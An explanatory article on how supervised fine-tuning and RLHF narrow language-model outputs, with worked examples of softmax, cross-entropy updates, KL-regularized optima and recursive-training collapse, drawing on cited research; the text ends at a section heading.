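# How RLHF and supervised fine-tuning can entrench the underrepresentation of low-probability outputs in language models

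## What does it mean for fine-tuning to underrepresent an unlikely output?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text in many different ways. In post-training, developers train the base model further on example answers, people's choices between answers, or automatic checks until it behaves like an assistant. Post-trained models follow instructions far better than base models, but their replies tend to vary less. Some return near-copies of one reply when a user asks the same open question many times. The replies that disappear may include good ones that were merely uncommon, such as an unusual phrasing, a feature of a minority dialect, or a less popular solution or opinion. Researchers disagree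 about how often this happens, which part of training causes it, and whether anyone can recover the missing replies.

### From scores to probabilities

Language models take in and produce text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model produces a reply by repeatedly predicting the next token from the tokens so far (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*).

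At each step the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T is a setting called temperature, normally 1. The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1, so raising one token's probability lowers the probability of others. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A phrase made of three unlikely tokens, each with a probability of 10%, comes up one time in a thousand.

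In an invented example, a model has to finish the sentence "For the pie she bought a basket of ..." with one of four words.

| Next word | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apples | 3 | 87.9% | 70.4% | 53.2% |
| cherries | 2 | 11.9% | 25.9% | 32.3% |
| quinces | 0 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 11.9% |
| gravel | −3 | under 0.001% | 0.2% | 2.6% |

Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the most likely word, and raising it spreads probability out, but neither changes the ranking of the words. Doubling the temperature adds variety by more than tripling the probability of "quinces", an uncommon but good answer. It also multiplies the probability of "gravel", a bad answer, by fifteen, because temperature rescales probabilities without regard to the quality of the answer.

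### The training methods

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, gives the example of a base model that answers a quiz question with another quiz question, because that is what usually comes next in its training text. According to the guide, post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, followed by preference training and then reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers written by people or other models. It adjusts the network to raise the probability of each token in those answers. It does so by minimizing the cross-entropy, the average of −log q, where q is the model's probability for the token that appears.

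Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on human judgements instead of examples. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divide it into three steps in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers sample answers from a model and ask people which they prefer. Second, they train another network, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Third, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model from which this training started. This is called the KL penalty because it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Its strength is β. One practical reason to include the penalty is that, as Casper and colleagues note, models trained without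 it often learn to output nonsense.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of human choices but no reward model. *WildTrace* (2026) describes each training item as a prompt, a preferred response and a less-preferred response. Training directly adjusts the language model to raise the likelihood of the preferred response relative to the other.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the model's answers. *Relax* (2026), a paper on training software, gives unit tests for code and symbolic checkers for mathematics as typical examples. The common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses the group's scores as the baseline for each answer. Training then makes answers that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely.

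### Rare forms and rare mistakes

A rare form is an acceptable output to which the base model gives low probability, such as "quinces". "Gravel" also has a low probability, but it is a mistake, which fine-tuning is meant to remove.

Some unlikely outputs, such as endless repetition, are mistakes rather than underrepresented styles. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a paper on development tools for language models, treats endless repetition as a failure that a model produces only occasionally. Ordinary reinforcement learning seldom samples this failure and therefore gives only a weak signal against it, so the paper's method steers the model to add one such failure to each group of sampled answers.

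The distinction matters because base models produce a great deal of bad text. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, describe base-model outputs as varied in meaning but often poor or off topic. They separate two effects of fine-tuning. The first is on how the model responds for a given theme or intent, which is what developers want to change. The second is on which themes and intents the model selects, where they argue the breadth of pretraining is often worth keeping. A drop in total variety can reflect both effects at once.

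Even among sensible answers, less variety can be an improvement. Casper and colleagues give the example of an assistant that is 90% sure the answer to a question is "yes". Answering "probably" every time is better than answering "yes" nine times in ten and "no" the tenth. They contrast this with preferences about the whole set of outputs, such as gender balance, which no single reply can satisfy or violate. Who decides what is acceptable also depends on the subject. A test suite can show whether an odd-looking program works, but no such check exists for a dialect feature or a minority opinion, so calling one a "rare form" is already a judgement.

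### Underrepresented compared with what?

Whether a fine-tuned model underrepresents an output depends on what we compare it with. Suppose the pie model outputs "quinces" 3.5% of the time before fine-tuning and 3% after. The fine-tuned model slightly underrepresents quinces relative to the base model. But if a survey found that 2% of cooks would choose quinces, the model overrepresents them relative to the cooks. And if apples, cherries and quinces are equally good answers that deserve equal shares, quinces should come up a third of the time, about eleven times as often as they do.

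Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model isolates what fine-tuning changed, so the base model is the natural baseline for claims about fine-tuning's effects. Springer and colleagues asked models of several sizes for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and compared each base model with its officially released post-trained counterpart. In both model families they studied, larger base models produced more varied stories, while larger post-trained models, prompted in the ordinary way, produced less varied ones. But the base model reflects whatever text its developers collected, and Casper and colleagues call it a convenient starting point rather than a principled one.

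Human answers to the same prompt provide an outside standard for a model's variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety by the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. For single-token answers, this is the sum of the squared probabilities. The pie model at temperature 1 has a collision probability of about 0.56, so its "effective" number of choices is 1/0.56, or about 1.8. The collision ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by the human population's. At R = 1 the model is as varied as the population, and at R = 2 it offers half as many effective choices.

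They applied this to four small instruction-tuned models. Compared with answers from three large opinion surveys, three of the four models were too narrow, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. For coding problems, they compared the models' programs with human-written ones by structural similarity rather than exact match, and the medians ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. One model, Qwen3.5-4B, was narrower than the survey respondents but more varied than the programmers. All four models had already been through post-training, so these ratios show a mismatch with people but not which stage of training produced it.

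A ratio of this kind also cannot show which outputs have become less common. If a population splits 90 to 10 on a question and a model splits 10 to 90, both have a collision probability of 0.82, even though the model gives the majority view only 10% of the time. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) acknowledges that its own measures can detect that a distribution has narrowed but not which perspectives have been lost. To show that a particular form is underrepresented, a researcher has to count how often that form appears.

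Equal shares are a sensible standard when all the good answers are known and there is no reason to favor one over another, as with the faces of a fair die. They make less sense for stories or essays, where no one can list every good answer. They are also a poor standard for public opinion, since they would give the same share to views held by very different numbers of people.

### Three meanings of "entrench"

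Entrenching underrepresentation can mean making a rare output less likely, as when training lowers the probability of quinces from 3.5% to 0.5%. Comparing the probabilities before and after training is enough to detect this.

Fine-tuning can also underrepresent an output by leaving in place a shortage that the base model already had. If 10% of cooks would choose quinces and the model chooses them 3.5% of the time both before and after fine-tuning, their share hasn't fallen, but it is still too low to reflect what cooks want. Casper and colleagues warn that biases in the pretrained model can persist through RLHF, which uses that model both as its starting point and as the reference for the KL penalty. This kind of shortage shows up only when the model's outputs are compared with an outside measure, such as a survey.

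To underrepresent an output can also mean that training makes its shortage hard to reverse. RLHF often runs in rounds, with people judging fresh samples from the current model. Casper and colleagues point out that if the reward model undervalues some feature, the feature gradually disappears from the samples, and raters then have no examples from which to correct the error. A steep drop in how often a model produces some kind of output doesn't show that the change is hard to reverse, since the model may still produce it as soon as a user asks.

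### Where the idea came from

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, posted in November 2022 by the pseudonymous researcher janus, describes the behavior of text-davinci-002, an instruction-following model that OpenAI then sold access to. When asked "are bugs real?", the model kept producing almost the same paragraph, saying that there is no one answer, and it gave many of the individual tokens more than 99% probability. The older base model, davinci, gave widely varied responses. The post borrowed the term "mode collapse" from research on generative adversarial networks, where it is a well-known problem.

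The contrast was clearer when the models were asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, slightly favoring 42, while text-davinci-002 heavily favored 97. janus noted that people are bad at picking random numbers, so a faithful imitation of a person should be uneven too. Further prompts therefore described the roll of a fair die, where every outcome should be equally likely, and text-davinci-002 still favored some outcomes over others.

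Raising the temperature did not help much. At 1.4 the replies barely changed, and at 1.9 they became incoherent, which is the gravel problem from the table on a larger scale. Sensible alternatives were usually still among the most likely tokens after the top one, but their probabilities had shrunk to near zero.

The post's original title attributed all this to RLHF. Within two weeks janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), because OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Commenters pointed to OpenAI's index of its models, which listed the method as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human labelers had rated 7 out of 7. The best-known example used against RLHF was therefore a case of SFT. Human preference had still influenced the training through the ratings, and according to one commenter, Jan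 Leike of OpenAI said that the rated samples came from "a mix of previously trained models", with few if any from base models. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, SFT could have reproduced its effects, but nobody outside OpenAI could check. The comparison with davinci was also weaker than it seemed, because janus thought that davinci was probably not the base model for text-davinci-002, although the likelier candidate gave similar random numbers. A later replication, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), disputed that RLHF had any special role.

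In 2023, Casper and colleagues listed mode collapse among the problems of RLHF. They suggested that it happens partly because reinforcement learning rewards a model for giving high-scoring answers with high probability, whereas pretraining trains it to match the frequencies in a body of text. They classed the problem as tractable, meaning that better methods could address it without abandoning RLHF. But they considered it a fundamental limitation that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society. They argued that this is because current techniques treat differences between raters as noise, so the majority's preferences prevail.

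### Four claims to test

Put so that evidence can count against it, the account makes four claims.

1. Rare forms become less probable after post-training than they were in the base model. Testing this takes the right base model, comparable prompts and a count of the forms themselves.
2. They fall by more than quality requires. The comparison has to leave out wrong, broken and off-topic outputs, or the removal of gravel will pass for a loss of quinces.
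3. They fall because they are rare. Raters may simply dislike a form on its merits, so the test is whether an uncommon form loses more ground than a common one of equal quality.
4. The fall is hard to undo. If a plain request, a different way of sampling or a little further training brings the form back at its old rate, this claim fails, even where the other three hold.

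## How does supervised fine-tuning lower the probability of forms its data rarely show?

SFT raises the probability of example answers and includes no examples of what to avoid. It can still make other acceptable answers less likely, because any probability the example answers gain must come from other answers. Whether a rare form becomes less likely depends mainly on how often it appears in the example answers and how many times the model is trained on them.

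### One example, one update

Suppose a shop's chatbot opens each reply with one of four greetings. The base model gives "Hello" a probability of 0.70, "Hi" 0.20, "Hey" 0.08 and "Howdy" 0.02. All four are acceptable, and "Howdy" is a rare form. To keep the arithmetic simple, each greeting is a single token.

The cross-entropy loss for one token is −log p(y), where y is the token in the example answer. Substituting the softmax formula at temperature 1 gives

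L = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Differentiating with respect to the logit of token i gives

∂L/∂z_i = p_i − 1 if i is the token in the example, and p_i otherwise

The gradient is therefore the model's predicted probabilities minus a "one-hot" label, which is 1 for the observed token and 0 for the others. Training moves each logit against its gradient. With a step size of 1, an example that begins with "Hello" raises that logit by 0.30 and lowers the other three by 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. An example that begins with "Howdy" raises its logit by 0.98 and lowers the others by 0.70, 0.20 and 0.08.

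| Greeting | Before | After one "Hello" example | After one "Howdy" example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | 0.700 | 0.786 | 0.544 |
| Hi | 0.200 | 0.136 | 0.256 |
| Hey | 0.080 | 0.061 | 0.116 |
| Howdy | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.083 |

After the "Hello" example, "Howdy" loses 18% of its probability, "Hey" loses 23%, and "Hi" loses 32%, so the rarest greeting loses the smallest fraction. A single "Howdy" example quadruples the probability of "Howdy" and also raises the probabilities of "Hi" and "Hey", because "Hello" loses so much.

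Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, describe these updates as a flow of logits from all the other tokens to the observed one, whether or not the others would have been good answers. In their example, training on "I like coffee" lowers the probability of "tea", which would have fitted the sentence just as well. They also point out that as long as any other token has some probability, training on the same example again shifts a little more of it to the observed token.

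### Why rarity alone is not enough

The second of these complaints holds only when the same answer keeps appearing in the data. Suppose instead that each greeting appears in the data as often as the model produces it. "Howdy" then appears in 2% of the examples, and each of these raises its logit by 0.98. Each of the other 98% lowers it by 0.02. The average change is 0.02 × 0.98 − 0.98 × 0.02 = 0, and it is also zero for the other three greetings.

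More generally, if form i makes up a share d_i of the data and the model gives it probability p_i, the average step in its logit is d_i − p_i. If "Howdy" makes up 5% of the data, training raises the model's probability for it to 5%. If it makes up only 1%, training lowers the probability to 1%. Once the model matches the data, individual steps still change the probabilities, but the average step in each logit is zero.

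So cross-entropy has no built-in bias against rare forms, and rarity alone can't explain why a form's probability falls. The same formula also shows how SFT can preserve an existing shortage. If "Howdy" appears 2% of the time in the training data and the model already gives it a 2% probability, the average step is zero, no matter how many of the shop's human staff say it.

### Data narrower than the base model

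Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowers a form's probability most directly when the training examples contain that form less often than the base model produces it. Pretraining text comes from a vast range of writers, while fine-tuning examples may come from a few dozen people following one set of instructions, or from a single other model. Li and colleagues argue that the one-sidedness of cross-entropy does more damage in SFT, where the data are limited in size and coverage, than in pretraining, where they are massive.

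Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, also blame small, curated datasets, which lead models to overfit to the dominant patterns. They distinguish "ignorance", the neglect of rare patterns in the fine-tuning data, from "forgetting", the erosion of what the base model had learned. They designed a loss function to counter both.

Some narrowing is intended. Developers want the model to stop answering a question with another question, and the example answers leave such replies out. But the update for an absent form depends only on the probabilities. If a rude greeting and "Howdy" both start at 2% and neither appears in the data, both receive the same downward push. The loss does not distinguish unwanted forms from acceptable but rare ones, so whoever chooses the examples must do so.

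Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can greatly reduce variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, which compares Olmo 3 models, the diversity score for story writing falls from 0.540 in the base model to 0.276 after SFT on instruction data, though some of the lost variety may have been low-quality output.

### One answer per prompt

Even a dataset with varied answers usually shows only one answer per prompt. *Improving Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models with Possibility Exploration Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes this as forcing a one-to-one mapping onto a task where many responses would be correct. *One Reference or Many?* (2026) notes that a single reference translation leaves most valid translations unobserved. For models that answer questions about images, *Multiplicity is an Inevitable and Inherent Challenge in Multimodal Learning* (2025) similarly points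 out that raising the probability of the one reference answer implicitly lowers the probability of valid answers that nobody wrote down.

This argument holds for each prompt alone, but not necessarily across a whole dataset. Suppose 1,000 prompts each call for a greeting, and a different member of staff answers each one. If 2% of the staff say "Howdy", about 20 of the prompts will have that answer. A network that treats the prompts as alike will pool their answers, and the average step for "Howdy" is again zero. One answer per prompt is then enough for the network to learn the right proportions.

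The outcome changes if the network learns to tell the prompts apart. Each prompt then has its own target, a single greeting with probability 1, so training pushes the probability of "Howdy" towards 0 on 980 prompts and towards 1 on the other 20. The model's greeting for a new prompt depends on which training prompts the new one resembles.

Collecting several answers per prompt reduces this problem. *Escaping the Mode Lottery* (2026) defines a loss that averages over K answers to each prompt instead of using one:

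L = (1/N) Σ_i (1/K) Σ_j ℓ(x_i, y_ij)

Here N is the number of prompts, x_i is a prompt, y_ij is one of its answers and ℓ is the ordinary loss on that answer. Setting K, the number of answers per prompt, to 1 gives standard SFT. Adding prompts teaches the model more about what users ask, while adding answers teaches it more about the range of replies to each question. A dataset with many prompts can still cover very little of that range.

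*One Reference or Many?* reports that earlier researchers found gains from multiple references in translation and image captioning, but noted that very different captions in one training batch may harm learning.

### Small samples

A fine-tuning dataset can lack a rare form by chance, even when nobody has narrowed the data. A form that makes up 2% of possible answers appears once in 50 examples on average, but the probability that it appears in none of them is 0.98^50, or about 36%. With 200 examples, that probability falls to about 2%.

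The effect of fine-tuning on a form depends on how many examples could have included it. A dataset of 100,000 answers may contain only 50 greetings, 50 replies about pies, or 50 replies to people who write in a particular dialect.

Random sampling is not biased against the form in the usual statistical sense, because the form's average share in the 64% of samples that include it is a little over 3%, which makes up for the samples that leave it out. But developers normally train on one sample, and the effect on variety doesn't average out. If a base model gives 20 uncommon greetings a probability of 2% each, or 40% in total, a random set of 50 examples will miss about seven of them. Uncommon greetings will still make up about 40% of the data on average, but only 13 or so different ones will appear. Training on that set lowers the probability of the seven missing greetings, even though no rule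 disfavors them.

### Repeated passes over the same data

Training often repeats the same examples over several full passes, called epochs. Each pass further lowers the probability of forms the sample underrepresents. In the greeting example, ten steps of size 1 on the same "Hello" answer raise the probability of "Hello" from 0.70 to about 0.94 and lower that of "Howdy" from 0.02 to about 0.006. A customer would then see "Howdy" about once in 155 conversations instead of once in 50.

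In a real network, learning one answer also affects others. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write the effect of one update as a product of three parts:

Δ log p(y | x_o) ≈ −η · A(x_o) · K(x_o, x_u) · G(x_u)

The formula gives the change in the model's log-probabilities for text o after an update on example u. G is the gradient from the greeting example, which is the predictions minus the one-hot label. K measures how strongly a change in the weights that affects u also affects o, so it measures how similar the two are within the network. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities, and η is the step size. Answers that resemble the training example in this sense receive part of the increase in its log-probability. The update also pushes down every answer other than the training example's, because the probabilities have to add up to 1.

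To see which effect is stronger, they fine-tuned Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and small Qwen1.5 models. They drew 5,000 random training examples from each of two public datasets, in which every prompt comes with a preferred answer and a less preferred one. SFT used only the preferred answers. For 500 of the training prompts, they measured the log-probability of many possible answers every 25 updates. The model had not been trained on most of these answers, which included the less preferred answer, rewordings by ChatGPT, answers to other questions, unrelated English sentences and scrambled words.

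Throughout training, the preferred answers became more probable and scrambled words became less probable. The probability of the less preferred answers, the rewordings and even the unrelated sentences rose slightly at first and then fell. Ren and Sutherland explain this reversal by the shrinking gradient. As the model becomes confident of the training answer, each update gets smaller, so the upward pull on similar answers weakens until the downward push is stronger. The same pattern appeared in five models of different sizes from the two families.

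The less preferred answers matter most here because Ren and Sutherland class them as reasonable responses that follow the instruction. Their probability fell during SFT because training continued on a different answer to the same question, not because SFT penalized them. Preference training does penalize rejected answers, and those penalties cause the squeezing effect.

During fine-tuning, the answers that the model had originally given lost probability faster than rewordings of the preferred answer did. Ren and Sutherland also compared two kinds of rewording, and the model usually gave higher probability to those that kept the format and changed the meaning than to those that kept the meaning and changed the format. They took this as a sign that SFT may attend to format more than to meaning. If so, training on conventionally phrased answers does less to support the probability of an unusual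 phrasing of the same content than that of a conventional phrasing of something else.

These curves track the probability of specific whole answers, each dozens of words long, which is a weaker measure than the probability of a form. For example, one "Howdy" reply can become less likely while "Howdy" replies as a group become more likely. The researchers also didn't choose the test answers for being rare. Their results show that SFT eventually lowers the probability of good answers that are not in its training data, but not that uncommon answers lose more probability than common ones of equal quality.

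Math problems are a better test of whether the losses matter, because a checker can exclude wrong answers. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3-8B on 12,000 problems and tested it on 500 others. The model had to answer without reasoning first. They measured how often at least one of N sampled answers was correct.

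| Passes over the data | 1 sample | 16 samples | 256 samples | About 4,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Accuracy rose with every training pass when the model was given one sample per problem, but fell with every pass when it was given 256 or more. The model was becoming more likely to give its top answer and less likely to produce the correct one when its top answer was wrong. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. The probability of the model's top answer to the test problems kept rising during training, but by the end only a small portion of its highly confident answers were correct. Easy problems contributed most, and towards the end of the first pass, further training on the easiest ones was already reducing the chance that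 a large set of samples would include a correct answer.

The table counts only correct answers, so the fall is a loss of acceptable outputs to which the model gave low probability, not the removal of bad ones. Two features of the experiment limit how far it applies to ordinary SFT. A model that answers a hard problem without working through it is largely guessing, and several thousand guesses at a short answer will often include the right one by luck. The comparison also begins after the first pass over the data, so it shows the effect of further passes and not the full change from the base model.

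Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, found a similar trade-off in models that do write out their working. They trained two small models for ten epochs on 30,000 reworded mathematics problems. The chance of a correct answer in one sample kept improving, while the chance of at least one correct answer in 4 or 32 samples peaked much earlier. They also drew 100 solutions to each test problem from Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion parameters). With longer training, the solutions contained fewer different final answers and fewer different sequences of arithmetic steps, and their text varied less in meaning. Most of the probability ended up on a single line of reasoning for each problem.

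The effect was milder with broader data. When Dang and colleagues trained a larger model for five epochs on 114,000 questions in mathematics, science and coding, its solutions still became less varied, but the chance of a correct answer in 16 or 32 samples kept rising, though more slowly. Repetition therefore seems to be most harmful when the data are narrow.

### Example answers written by other models

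Many example answers now come from language models instead of people, as some of those used to train text-davinci-002 did. The model that writes the answers may already produce a form too rarely, and a finite set of its answers may leave that form out entirely.

The answers may also resemble one another more than they appear to. When Ren and Sutherland trained on different kinds of response, the fine-tuned models treated all ChatGPT-written responses as very similar, regardless of meaning. Training on one raised the probability of the others. Ren and Sutherland suggest that a model's characteristic idioms and phrases act as a fingerprint. A dataset written by a single model could therefore push consistently towards one way of writing, even if its topics vary.

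Losses of rare forms can build up when each new model is trained on the previous model's output. Suppose every model copies the proportions in its training data exactly and then generates 50 examples to train the next. A greeting that starts at 2% has a 36% chance of being missing after one round and 53% after two. Once it is missing from a round, it cannot return, because it no longer appears in any later model's training data.

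In the best-known treatment of this process, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved that, under exact copying, repeated sampling must eventually leave a single output. Each output's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability, so a greeting that starts at 2% has a 2% chance of replacing all the others. Even here, no rule works against rare forms, but they start closer to zero, so a smaller drop eliminates them.

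Their language-model experiment had more mixed results. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a very small model, on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement dataset of the same size, and trained the next generation on that. Later generations produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, at the expense of rarer text. They also introduced errors, producing text that the first model would never have written. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-colored tails. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

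The decline in that experiment came partly from chance in sampling and partly from beam search, which the models used to generate their datasets. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing at random, so each round favored likely text from the start. The setup also differs from ordinary SFT, in which a developer usually starts from a base model trained on human writing and fine-tunes it over a few stages. That base model still assigns some probability to forms that the latest examples lack.

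*Success Can Still Fail* (2026) summarizes later research showing that expected error stays bounded, at least in linear regression, when developers keep the original data and add each new synthetic set to it. Selecting which outputs to keep can instead concentrate probability on the preferred ones and reduce diversity.

In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) simulated both practices on points drawn from an uneven mixture of clusters. In some runs each generation's data replaced the previous data, and in others the data accumulated. Some runs also used selection, keeping only the generated points that best matched a limited reference. After 200 rounds, they measured the share of points in the smallest cluster.

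| Points per round | Accumulate | Accumulate and select | Replace | Replace and select |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.279 | 0.165 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 300 | 0.212 | 0.169 | 0.109 | 0.000 |
| 500 | 0.243 | 0.159 | 0.205 | 0.012 |

With only 100 points per round, replacing the data erased the smallest cluster even without selection, as the small-sample argument predicts. Larger samples protected the cluster, but adding selection removed all or nearly all of it. Accumulating the data preserved the cluster, though selection still left it smaller. The effect of selection depends on the reference, and a reference close to the minority cluster should favor that cluster. The lesson therefore applies to answers unlike those the selector favors, which will often but not always be the rare ones.

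These are simulated points, not sentences, and 200 rounds is far more than any SFT pipeline uses. Qiao and colleagues also ran a small language test, repeatedly fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on news summaries. A filter kept the generated text that most resembled articles on technology. The resulting models did worse on other topics than models trained on a random selection. This supports the idea that a narrow filter weakens a model outside the filter's range, but the test measured general performance on those topics and didn't identify any form that disappeared.

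Counting a category can also hide a loss within it. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained image generators on a mixture of real pictures and slightly distorted pictures from the previous generator. After six rounds, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The classifier was labeling blurred versions of other items as bags, while realistic bags became rarer. Similarly, counting every reply with a dropped "g" as dialect could hide the loss of grammar that the dialect's speakers would recognize.

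## Why does optimizing for human preference favor what is already common?

SFT trains a model to match the proportions in its training data, while RLHF trains it to give answers that people prefer. A model can do the latter without giving each answer a probability equal to the share of people who like it. The highest-scoring mix of answers turns small differences in preference into very large differences in probability. On its own, this lowers the probability of whatever raters like less, whether common or rare. It disadvantages rare forms in particular if raters tend to prefer familiar text, and there is some evidence that they do.

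### The highest-scoring mix of answers

For a given prompt, RLHF maximizes the average reward minus the KL penalty:

J(p) = Σ_y p(y) r(y) − β Σ_y p(y) log( p(y) / p_ref(y) )

Here r(y) is the reward model's score for answer y, p(y) is the probability of that answer under the model in training, and p_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, which is usually the model after SFT. The second sum is the KL divergence between the two models. The highest possible J comes from

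p*(y) = p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the optimum takes the reference model and multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its reward.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Rearranging the formula for p* gives r(y) = β log(p*(y)/p_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward in J makes the reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

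J(p) = β log Z − β Σ_y p(y) log( p(y) / p*(y) )

The first term doesn't depend on p. The sum is the KL divergence between p and p*, which is zero if they match and positive otherwise, so J is highest when they match. DPO has the same optimum.

Dividing the formula for one answer, a, by the formula for another, b, removes Z:

p*(a) / p*(b) = [ p_ref(a) / p_ref(b) ] × exp( [r(a) − r(b)] / β )

Training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by a factor that depends only on β and the gap between their rewards.

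### When two answers score the same

If the rewards are equal, the factor is exp(0) = 1 for any β. The shop's chatbot says "Hello" 70% of the time and "Howdy" 2% of the time, a ratio of 35 to 1. If raters like the two greetings equally, the optimum keeps that ratio, even with a weaker penalty. Any shortage of "Howdy" that pretraining or SFT created therefore remains after RLHF, even with a perfect reward model.

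Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the simplest case, because every correct answer scores 1 and every wrong answer scores 0. Suppose the reference model gives a common correct solution 40% of the time, a rare correct solution 10% of the time, and wrong answers 50% of the time. As β approaches zero, the wrong answers disappear from the optimum and the two solutions rise to 80% and 20%. Dymetman calls this the filtered model, because it is the reference model with the wrong answers removed. The rare solution is twice as common at this optimum as in the reference model, so if real training makes it less common, something other than the optimum must be the cause.

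### When one answer scores slightly higher

Small differences in reward have a large effect when the penalty is weak. The table shows two answers that are equally likely under the reference model, one with a reward 0.1 higher than the other.

| β | Odds in favor of the higher-scoring answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 |
| 0.001 | more than 10^43 to 1 |

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as a commonly used weight for the KL penalty. With a penalty that weak, almost all the probability goes to the answers with the highest reward.

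However, the rarer answer can have the higher reward. "Howdy" would become as likely as "Hello" if its reward were higher by β × log 35, which is about 0.36 when β is 0.1 but only 0.036 when β is 0.01. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in a small simulation with two groups of good answers. The rarer group had a reward of 1 and the more common group 0.75. The formula predicted that the rarer group would become the more likely one once β fell below about 0.132, and in the simulation this happened between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

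A weak KL penalty lets training make a rare form more common if raters prefer it, and nearly eliminate it if they like it slightly less than the alternatives. The optimal policy adds no bias against rare forms to the reference model's own, so whether a rare form gains or loses probability depends on which answers the reward model scores higher.

### When four raters in five agree

Reward models usually learn their scores from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of a rater choosing a over b is

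exp(r(a)) / [ exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)) ]

The odds that a rater picks a are then exp(r(a) − r(b)). If 80% of raters prefer a, those odds are 4 to 1 and the reward gap is log 4, or about 1.39. Putting this into the ratio above gives

p*(a) / p*(b) = [ p_ref(a) / p_ref(b) ] × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) works through a case in which four raters in five prefer one answer and the fifth prefers another, with a KL penalty weight of β = 0.1. If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, the trained model favors the majority's answer by 4 to the 10th power to one, so it gives the other answer about once in a million replies.

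The next table shows how often the less popular answer appears at the optimum, again with an even reference model.

| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 49% | 40% | 1.8% |
| 60 to 40 | 40% | 1.7% | practically 0 |
| 80 to 20 | 20% | 0.0001% | practically 0 |

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. They apply the argument to opinions using a hypothetical survey on how to reduce inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage and 20%, 15% and 10% choose three other policies. If the reference model gives all four options equal probability and β = 0.1, the optimal model chooses a higher minimum wage in more than 99.99% of its replies.

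The same arithmetic applies to style and problem-solving. If raters slightly prefer one of two synonyms, a model may use that one nearly every time. In another example from the same paper, 60% of the preferred solutions to a geometry problem use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. If only coordinates work on a harder problem, a model at the optimum for β = 0.1 would try them about once in 59 attempts.

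These figures describe an ideal optimum, and the real effect can be smaller for two reasons. First, the rewards may be scaled down. Halving every reward has the same effect on the optimum as doubling β, so the table holds only if the scores keep the Bradley–Terry scale. Second, developers often stop training before the model gets near the optimum.

Some of the lost variety may also be error. Slocum and colleagues trained on a dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and they cite research that attributes much of this disagreement to random noise. If the 20% who chose an answer did so by mistake, a model that almost never gives that answer is doing what the raters wanted. The formula does not distinguish between mistakes and considered minority views.

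### Preference collapse

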